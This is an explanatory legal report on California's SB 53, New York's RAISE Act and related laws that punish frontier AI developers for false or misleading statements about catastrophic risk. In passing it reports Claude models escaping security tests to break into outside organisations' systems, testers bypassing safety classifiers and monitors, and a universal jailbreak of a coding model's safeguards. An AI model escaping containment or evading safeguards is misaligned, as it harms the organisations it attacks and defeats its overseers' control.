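# Legal penalties for false or misleading statements about catastrophic AI risk

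## What AI developers say about catastrophic risk, and how it can mislead

In 2025 California and New York passed laws that forbid developers of the most capable AI models to make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of those models. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has been in force since January 2026. New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Older statutes against securities fraud and deceptive business practices cover some of the same statements. The worst catastrophes have not happened, so a developer that talks about them is usually giving a judgment, which can mislead even if every fact behind it is correct.

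SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a large frontier developer and has extra duties.

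Experts disagree about how likely such events are, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested before the law passed.

### Who can check

Companies hold most of the evidence about the models they build, and SB 53 reflects this. As Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, the law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and it empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The need for verification was plain before the law, since Bommasani and colleagues had found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry.

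Anyone can probe a released model by using it, but outsiders can't do this with a model that stays inside the company. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* described an internal Anthropic model that appeared more powerful than the best one the company offered and that Anthropic did not plan to release.

Outsiders see more than the public only when developers invite them to. Anthropic and OpenAI gave two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to unpublished versions of their classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests. The government testers found several ways around these filters, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The paper also says that a staff member at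 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

The terms of such invitations vary. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. A few weeks later, METR had a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

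*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the company, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged the ties. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once, which is some evidence that it does not simply approve whatever it sees, but Anthropic could still revoke its authority.

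### Where developers speak of it

The basic document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework". Anthropic revises the policy often. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, six weeks after version 3.3.

Developers publish a transparency report with a new model, often in the form of a system card, which describes the model's abilities, testing and safeguards. Some of what they publish about their models is plain. For example, Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that "the research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run" for new versions of Codex, its coding model.

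Some developers also issue periodic risk reports that each cover several models. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company has since added a yearly Public Benefit Report on progress towards its charter, in which its president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith" (Anthropic, 2026).

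Developers do not make all their statements about catastrophic risk public. SB 53 requires them to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning the use of models inside the company, for instance to write its code or run its experiments. Rival researchers and journalists would not see these summaries, so they could not point out an understatement in one.

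A company that sells shares must also describe its risks to investors. A company files a Form S-1 before it first offers stock to the public, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors among the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 pages. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the dangers Anthropic listed include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing's cover page carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, so the official form does not mean that a regulator has verified the contents.

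Finally, people speak most freely in interviews, essays and posts, where they often give numerical estimates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, put the probability of AI killing humans within the next decade above 10 percent, in an estimate that accompanied The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

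### Four kinds of statement

A single document can contain statements that a court or regulator would have to test in different ways, so it helps to sort them by what would prove them wrong.

A report of fact describes something that happened, such as "we ran this test" or "the model did this", and records can settle whether it is true. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described how Claude models had reached the open internet during security tests and broken into the systems of three organizations. The company had found the incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that the first search had missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and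 found no other case as severe. A report of fact can thus be wrong without anyone having lied. The July account was incomplete, but Anthropic had labelled it as its current understanding and promised updates.

When a company claims compliance, by saying "we followed our framework" or "no model has crossed the threshold", it is comparing facts with a rule. The claim can be wrong because the company has the facts wrong or because it reads the rule too generously. Anthropic, for example, has an early warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". A reader can therefore accept a developer's estimate of the danger and still doubt that it has applied its own rule correctly.

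A promise about future conduct is not false when it is made, unless the speaker has no intention of keeping it. In an essay of September 2026, which Gyges quotes, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and added that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now." The limits of such a promise also matter. The essay also proposed that the industry pace its progress, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will embed the evaluators on its own but will do the rest only if its competitors join in.

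Most statements about catastrophic risk are estimates of how large or likely a danger is. Even the headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are estimates, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Axios reported that the company raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in that report, and cited the recent security incidents as a reason.

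Outsiders can examine the support for a risk estimate, but no record can show whether it was right, as a transcript can for a report of fact. When Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* put the risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible", METR (2026) agreed but judged several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR was more critical of a related conclusion, that the risk from AI that automates research was very low. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from early 2026, found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the conclusion may still have been correct.

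Estimates are also easy to compare wrongly because they cover different risks. Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is for AI from any developer, over no stated period. The "low" in the risk report is for particular Anthropic models, so both estimates can be sincere.

### Reasons to understate, and sometimes to overstate

Developers have reason to avoid publishing a high estimate of catastrophic risk. It invites questions from regulators and the public, and under the company's own framework it may call for stronger safeguards or a delay. Charnock and colleagues note that developers worry even about disclosing plain facts, such as that a model works with little human oversight, because doing so could attract scrutiny.

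Safeguards annoy customers. In September 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to list their shares, OpenAI warned users of its new Astra model that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. Anthropic, by contrast, told customers that its updated models would intervene 85 percent less often on medical or biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Better filters could achieve that with no loss of safety, so the figure isn't evidence that anyone understated a risk. But it does show that a company has a commercial reason to describe the danger as small enough to justify fewer interventions. The Straits Times also reported that Anthropic said in its prospectus that the return on safety spending was unclear and that it needed to release new models steadily to stay competitive.

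Developers can also have an incentive to overstate the risk. A company that calls its product dangerous implies that it is powerful, and presents itself as the responsible party to build it. The State of AI, a website on the industry, says "Doom talk has been good for Anthropic". A grave warning in a prospectus also makes it harder for investors who later lose money to complain that they weren't warned.

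Observers disagreed about how Anthropic's stock offering had influenced what the company said about AI's dangers. Keverenge (2026), in *Claude maker warns that advanced AI could be a 'catastrophic' threat*, saw the company's darkest warnings as part of its pitch to investors. Mowshowitz thought the finished filing played the danger down "quite a lot" so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company.

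### Falsehood, half-truth and shading

This report uses a fictional developer as its example from here on. Before releasing a new model, the developer asks five internal assessors to estimate the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe. They answer 2, 4, 8, 10 and 15 percent. Each can defend their answer on the available evidence, and no competent assessor could defend a figure below 2 or above 15, so the reasonable range is 2 to 15 percent. The company weighs the answers and makes 8 percent, about one chance in twelve, its own best estimate. It then publishes only one sentence about the risk: "we assess the risk as very low".

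If the company had written instead that none of its assessors put the risk above 5 percent, the statement would have been outright false, and the five answers would prove it.

Suppose it had written only that one of its assessors put the risk at 2 percent. That would be a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, in this case the four higher answers. Half-truths can be careless as well as deliberate, and a small omission can be enough to create one. Three days after publishing a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected the text to make clear that its testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) includes this change in the list of corrections at the front. Readers of the first version could have placed more confidence in the monitoring system than the test justified.

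An omission can matter far more than that. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed a gap in its August 2026 risk report: until April 2026, the filters had not covered contractors' conversations with its models, about 133 million in all. A company that knew of such a gap and said only that its models have the filters would be telling a half-truth.

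Now suppose the fictional developer, whose own best estimate is 8 percent, had published 2 percent. This is shading, which means reporting a more convenient figure than one's best estimate while staying inside the reasonable range. A competent assessor does hold the 2 percent view, and no fact about the model contradicts it, but the public hears of a risk one quarter the size of the one the company believes in. Outsiders cannot distinguish shading from an honest low estimate unless they know about the 8 percent, because the published number is the same. A company that wanted to overstate the risk could shade upwards and publish 15 percent.

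The sentence that the developer did publish is harder to classify than any of these because "very low" doesn't specify a number. If readers take it to mean a couple of percent, it is shading. Others may take it to mean one chance in a thousand, which is nowhere near any of the five assessors' estimates and well outside the reasonable range. The sentence also omits the colleague's estimate of 15 percent. The company can reply that "very low" was a matter of opinion, or that it meant low compared with other models.

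## What the statutes forbid and how they punish it

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) bars a frontier developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk of its own frontier models or about how it manages that risk. It also bars a large frontier developer from making such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its own frontier AI framework. Both bans were enacted in section 22757.12(e) of the Business and Professions Code, which exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The penalty, in section 22757.15, does not apply to every company the bans cover.

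### The speaker and the subject

The ban applies to companies that train frontier models. It does not cover companies that only use, host or build on another company's model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which analyzes New York's act. That act borrows California's definitions. An outside evaluator such as METR is not a frontier developer either. If an evaluator wrongly vouched for a model, the ban would apply only to a developer that repeated the claim.

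SB 53 covers statements by the developer but has no rule for deciding when an individual's statement counts as the developer's. A court would probably treat what a chief executive says on the company's behalf as the company's own statement. It is less clear how a court would treat a researcher's personal estimate, such as Evan Hubinger's.

The statement must also be about the developer's own frontier models. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent covers AI from any developer, so the Attorney General would have trouble treating it as a statement about Anthropic's models. The "low" rating in Anthropic's risk report is plainly about them. A false statement about an unreleased model can also break the ban, because a model qualifies as a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development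 and storage as well as its use. Outsiders are least able to notice false statements about unreleased models.

The definition counts only harm from a single incident, so it excludes damage that builds up over thousands of small incidents. Falls in share prices don't count as damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and the risk from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere (unless the other source is itself a general-purpose AI model). A developer could lie about any of these without breaking this part of SB 53, though the lie might well break another law.

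The definition also gives developers a possible defense, though a weak one. Catastrophic risk means a "foreseeable and material risk", so a company accused of playing down a danger could argue that the danger was too small to qualify and that its statement was therefore not about catastrophic risk. A court would have good reason to reject this argument. The statement "our model poses no catastrophic risk" is about catastrophic risk on any ordinary reading, and the defense would let the company win by assuming that its statement was true. Still, the Attorney General may have to spend part of a case on how large the risk was.

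SB 53 does not limit the ban to particular documents or audiences. The act does not define "statement", and a system card, a prospectus, an interview and a confidential summary for the state can all contain one. The legislature told courts to construe the act liberally and found that the government and the public need "timely and accurate information", both of which favor a broad reading. The ban applies to exaggeration as well as understatement, so a developer that overstated its model's danger to make it sound powerful could also be making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

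The ban on misleading statements covers half-truths, but a company that says nothing at all about a subject does not break it. Other parts of SB 53 limit how much a large developer can leave out. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It generally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could compare it with the published one. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, so they can lawfully publish nothing about catastrophic risk.

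### Claims about the developer's own framework

The second sentence of the ban applies only to large frontier developers because only they must have a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its models internally.

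A claim of compliance is easier to test than a risk estimate because an investigator can compare the company's conduct with its own rule. SB 53 also makes it a violation for a company to break its own framework. If the fictional developer's framework promises a test by outside experts before every release and the company skips one, it has committed one violation. If it then announces that it followed its framework, it has probably committed a second.

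But the developer writes the rule, because the act lists only the subjects that a framework must address. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder for the Attorney General to enforce than a commitment to a named test and passing score. The developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes and explains any material change within 30 days. Even a specific rule can leave room for argument, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold show.

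### The good-faith exception

The ban does not require the Attorney General to prove that the company knew its statement was false. The company's state of mind becomes relevant through the exception, which applies only if the statement was both reasonable and made in good faith. A company that sincerely believed a claim but never checked it would not qualify, because the statement would not be reasonable. Publishing a claim the company did not believe would fail the good-faith condition, even if someone else could reasonably have believed it.

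The phrase "under the circumstances" means that a court would consider what the company knew and could have found out when it spoke. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 account of its security incidents left out a fourth incident because the company's first search was incomplete. If anyone challenged that account under SB 53, the later discovery would not settle the matter. A court would ask whether the first search was reasonable and whether Anthropic honestly presented the result as provisional.

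The act does not specify which side has to prove good faith and reasonableness. The burden of proof could decide close cases, because the company holds most of the evidence. It is also unsettled whether a company acts in good faith when it publishes a defensible estimate that is lower than its own.

The exception applies only to the ban on false and misleading statements. A large developer cannot use it to excuse failing to publish a required document, missing the deadline for reporting an incident, or not following its framework.

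### One million dollars, and only from large developers

A large frontier developer that violates the ban faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The act does not list factors for judging severity. It also does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a company that repeats one false sentence in a system card, a blog post and an interview has committed one violation or three.

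A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that can owe it, which has revenue of just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. If the penalty deters them, the investigation and publicity will probably matter more than the money.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty under SB 53. A customer, investor or rival can report a developer's lie but cannot collect the penalty. However, SB 53 preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so the same statement may also lead to a case under the Unfair Competition Law or the securities laws.

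The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. The first sentence of the ban binds every frontier developer, but a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk owes no penalty under this act. This gap matters because the size test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies, and a well-funded start-up can train an extremely powerful model before it sells much. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 would become a large frontier developer in 2027, and until then it could make false statements about its models without risking the penalty.

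The ban still has some use against such a company. It makes the statement unlawful, which may help a plaintiff suing under another statute, and it gives employees a violation to report.

### How the legislature rewrote the ban in 2025

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have set penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and up to 30 percent for repeat offenses. SB 53 relies on disclosure, so it matters more whether what companies disclose is true.

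The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on July 16, 2025, describes the bill and the amendments that its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had accepted. At that point the ban had no good-faith exception and applied only to large developers, which the amendments defined as companies with more than $100 million in revenue that had trained a model above the computing threshold. The amendments also extended the ban to false statements about a company's compliance with its own safety protocol, later called the framework.

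They also filled in the penalty, which had been left blank, with a scale based on what the company knew and how much danger it created. An unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe carried a maximum penalty of $10,000, which a company could avoid the first time by correcting the problem within 30 days. The maximum was $100,000 if the violation was either knowing or dangerous, and $1 million if it was both. Only a company's second or later knowing and dangerous violation carried a maximum of $10 million.

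Eight weeks later, for a hearing on September 11, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection produced a new analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). It listed the changes that legislators had made to address the opposition's concerns. Two of these directly affected the ban: legislators added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The exception removed liability for mistakes made despite taking care. Suppose the fictional developer had checked its records properly and announced that every model had passed a test, but a logging error had hidden one failure. The announcement would have violated the ban in the July draft, though with little or no penalty, but it is lawful under the final September text. The developer's mental state affected only the size of the penalty in the July draft, whereas in the final text it helps determine whether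 there was a violation.

The change lowered the maximum penalty only for companies that repeatedly and knowingly created serious danger. The maximum stayed at $1 million for a first violation of that kind and rose tenfold for a knowing violation that endangered nobody. For an unknowing, harmless violation, it rose from $10,000 to $1 million, although the exception now excuses many of those violations and a court would presumably set a low penalty for the rest.

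To obtain more than $100,000 under the July scale, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the violation itself created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. That is plausible to prove about a missing safeguard but much harder to prove about a sentence in a report, because the danger usually comes from the model and would have existed whatever the company wrote. The final text removes this obstacle. The September version is therefore tougher on a first deliberate lie about risk than the draft it replaced, even though the analysis presents the new maximum as a reduction.

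The September amendments also extended the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk to frontier developers of any size, but raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Companies with revenue between those figures were still subject to the ban but no longer faced the penalty for violating it.

Other deletions made false statements harder to find. The legislature dropped the July version's requirement for yearly audits by independent firms from 2030. Auditors would have reported whether a company had substantially complied with its safety protocol and where the protocol was too unclear to tell, and sent a summary to the Attorney General. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had defended the audits by pointing out that teachers don't let students grade their own exams. The legislature also replaced the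 public posting of risk assessments for internal use with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency.

Business groups still considered the penalties too harsh. In a joint letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, which they didn't get. Their objection has some force against the filing and reporting duties, which apply even to companies that act in good faith. It is much weaker against the false-statement ban, which covers only material falsehoods and exempts reasonable mistakes. Anthropic supported the bill and wrote that it would formalize what the company and many of its competitors already did.

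### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed on the condition that lawmakers amend it. In her memorandum, she criticized "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendment passed the second chamber on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27.

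The two versions treat false statements differently. An early New York State Senate print of the 2025 bill would have forbidden large developers to "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or regarding the documents that the act required, which included the company's safety protocol and its reports of safety incidents. The National Law Review described the act in nearly the same words before the amendment. A false remark about risk in an interview would not have been covered unless it concerned one of these documents.

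The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's ban and its good-faith exception almost word for word. It drops the word "knowingly" and the link to required documents. The ban now covers any statement by a frontier developer, wherever made, about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk.

Lawyers often describe the amendment as a concession to industry, and it did reduce the penalties. It cut the 2025 bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The early print also allowed the Attorney General to seek court orders, but the new section on violations does not provide for them.

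The new version is in some ways stricter about what it forbids, though. A company that carelessly published a false safety claim would not have broken the 2025 rule, because it didn't know the claim was false. It can break the new one, because a careless claim may not be reasonable under the circumstances. The 2025 wording was stricter on two smaller points. It expressly mentioned omissions, while the new text reaches an omission only if it makes a statement misleading. It also applied "materially" only to misleading statements, so read literally, it covered even an unimportant falsehood if the company knew about it.

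As in California, New York's ban binds every frontier developer, but its penalties apply only to large ones. The Attorney General brings the case, and the act gives private parties no right to sue over violations. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

The main difference between the states is who supervises the companies from day to day. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, paid for by the large developers, to carry out the act. The office can make rules, whereas California's law grants no such broad power, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. In principle, the office could require developers to publish more detail about their risk assessments, which would give the Attorney General more statements to check. The office can also penalize a developer $1,000 a day for not correcting false information in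 its registration, but the statute requires the registration to cover matters such as addresses and owners, not how dangerous the models are.

Federal policy could weaken California's and New York's laws. President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine says both laws could be prime targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a court or Congress would have to act. The outcome could also affect Illinois, which enacted its own frontier AI law in 2026.

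### Answers to regulators in Europe and Washington

The European Union's AI Act also punishes misleading information, but more narrowly. The European Commission can demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, a category that includes frontier models. Under Article 101, if a company intentionally or negligently responds with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026.

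This provision covers far fewer statements than SB 53 but allows much larger fines. It applies only to information given in reply to a request, so it does not cover false statements in an interview or a blog post. It also covers "incomplete" information, so a developer can be fined for leaving things out of a reply. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for one misleading answer.

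Article 99 of the same act penalizes misleading answers to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organizations that certify certain high-risk AI products. The maximum fine is €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. These rules have applied since August 2025. They matter less for statements about catastrophic risk because the Commission, not the national authorities, supervises the models themselves.

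Section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code has long made it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement, or to conceal a material fact by a trick or scheme, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The speaker need not be under oath. The law would cover a developer that lied to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation about its safeguards, since the center is part of the Department of Commerce. It would also cover a lie in a prospectus filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

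Section 1001 is the only provision here that carries a prison sentence, normally up to five years, and it applies to individual employees as well as companies. It is also the hardest to use. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the speaker knew the statement was false, which is hard to do when the statement is a reasonable but insincere estimate. The law doesn't ordinarily apply to statements a company makes only to the public or only to a state.

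| Provision | Speaker | Audience | Mental state | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers (penalty for large ones only) | Anyone | No knowledge required; exempt if in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation | California Attorney General | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers (penalty for large ones only) | Anyone | No knowledge required; exempt if in good faith and reasonable | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | New York Attorney General | January 2027 |
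| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | European Commission, in reply to a request | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Anyone answering a request under the act | National authorities and notified bodies | None required; intent or negligence affects the amount | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small companies) | National authorities | August 2025 |
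| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Any person or company | Federal government | Knowing and willful | Usually five years in prison; fines of $250,000 for a person or $500,000 for a company, or twice the gain or loss if that is more | US Department of Justice | 1948 |

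## When a statement counts as material, false or misleading

SB 53 and the RAISE Act forbid "materially false or misleading" statements but define none of these words. The words are familiar from securities law, especially Rule 10b-5, the Securities and Exchange Commission's general rule against fraud in buying and selling securities. That rule forbids untrue statements of material fact, as well as leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the speaker's other statements misleading. A court interpreting the AI laws will probably start with the many rulings on Rule 10b-5.

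"False" is the simplest of the three terms. A statement is false if the facts contradicted it when the speaker made it, even if no one meant to deceive. Estimates are harder to classify as true or false because courts judge opinions by separate rules.

### To whom a falsehood must matter

The Supreme Court set the test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what a company had told shareholders before a vote. A fact counts as material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would seem important to a reasonable shareholder who was choosing how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test that covered anything a shareholder "might" find important, because companies would bury shareholders in trivia.

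SB 53 does not mention shareholders, votes or purchases, so it is unclear whose decisions determine whether a statement is material. Other areas of law offer at least two alternatives. In *Kungys v. United States* (1988), a citizenship case, the Supreme Court called a false statement material if it had a natural tendency to influence the official body that received it. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, asks whether a claim is likely to affect which products consumers buy or how they use them.

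Whether materiality is judged from the viewpoint of investors or of the public and officials can decide a case. A shareholder can't lose more than the value of the shares, so for the owners of a $10 billion company, an accident that costs the world $10 billion is about as bad as one that costs $1 trillion. The difference matters a great deal to the people who would bear the rest of the loss. Investors may also care little about a model that never leaves the company, though that model may worry officials most.

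The legislature's finding that both the government and the public need accurate information suggests that a court should consider both audiences. The *Kungys* test is well suited to the confidential summaries that developers send to the state, since only officials read them. For a system card or an interview, a court might ask what a reasonable member of the public would find important. That standard is harder to apply because most people make no particular decision based on a system card. They do decide whether to support stricter laws or work for the company, but a court would have to accept that such decisions count.

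### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

The Supreme Court has a test for the materiality of events that, like an AI catastrophe, may never happen. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a company that denied three times that it was in merger talks while the talks were under way. The Court held that the materiality of such an event depends on balancing how likely it is against how much it would matter to the company. Even an unlikely merger can be material to a small company, because it would transform the company.

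Suppose the fictional developer also estimates the chance that its model will help someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Its own estimate is three in a million, but it publishes one in a million. The difference of 0.0002 percentage points is far too small for any test of the model to detect. Yet multiplying each probability by 10 million deaths gives an average of 30 deaths for the company's own estimate and 10 for the published one, so the company has concealed 20 expected deaths. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it weighs safety rules, so the gap is worth about $260 million. A carmaker that hid a brake defect expected to cause 20 deaths could hardly argue that the information was immaterial.

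The same arithmetic gives absurd results. If an event would kill all 8 billion people on Earth, misstating its probability by one in a billion amounts to eight expected deaths. If a developer publishes 2 percent instead of its own 8 percent for an incident that kills 51 people, the fewest that SB 53 counts, the understatement amounts to only about three. By this measure, the rounding error about extinction is worse than the fourfold understatement. Every remark about extinction would be material, and the requirement would no longer filter anything out.

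A court does not have to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by its magnitude, because *Basic* calls for balancing the two and the test in *TSC* is what a reasonable person would consider important. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a two-in-a-billion risk on the evidence, so no reasonable reader would rely on the difference. A more workable test is whether the accurate statement would have changed what someone did. A small correction could meet that test if it moved a model across a threshold in the developer's framework and so required new safeguards.

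Courts can't ignore weak evidence of severe harm. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug company had received a small number of reports that its best-selling cold remedy destroyed people's sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were immaterial because they were not statistically significant, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An AI developer with two or three alarming test results could not safely assume that they were too few to be material.

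### Half-truths and silence

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if another regulation required the company to speak. An omission violates that part only if it makes something the company did say misleading. The Court compared a child who says nothing about eating a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert. In the case, a Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulfur fuel oil, and Macquarie did not discuss with investors an upcoming international rule that would restrict the oil's use in ships. When it later announced that demand for its storage had fallen, its share price dropped by about 41 percent.

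The SB 53 ban also requires a statement, so a court would probably read it the same way. A company that does speak need not disclose everything. In *Brody v. Transitional Hospitals* (2002), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the securities rules forbid misleading statements but not incomplete ones. If the fictional developer reports that its model passed a test on biological weapons, it need not add how the model did on an unrelated hacking test. But the report would be a half-truth if it left out that the model had failed a harder version of the same test.

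OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how one added fact can affect whether a statement is misleading. OpenAI had testers spend 3,526 hours attacking a filter on its coding model, and the card concludes that their results "demonstrate a high level of effort necessary to bypass this component". That sentence could mislead on its own, because the UK's AI Security Institute spent only about 10 hours on the safeguards before it found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past them that works on many different requests. The jailbreak succeeded on about 78 percent of the prohibited requests in a test set, given up to 200 tries at each. But the card also reports this result, so readers can consider it when judging the first claim.

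### Risks described as hypothetical

A warning can also mislead if it presents a risk as something that may happen when it already has. The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning in 2021, when it ruled that investors could sue Google's parent, Alphabet. In 2018 Google had discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Google staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet had already told investors that security failures could harm its business, and in two quarterly reports after the discovery it said its risk factors had not materially changed.

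The court went further in a 2023 ruling on Facebook. The company had warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, though it knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet damaged its business. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because Facebook had described the misuse itself as hypothetical. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in 2024 but dismissed it without deciding the case. Both Ninth Circuit rulings concerned only whether the suits could go ahead, and neither binds a California state court that hears a case under SB 53.

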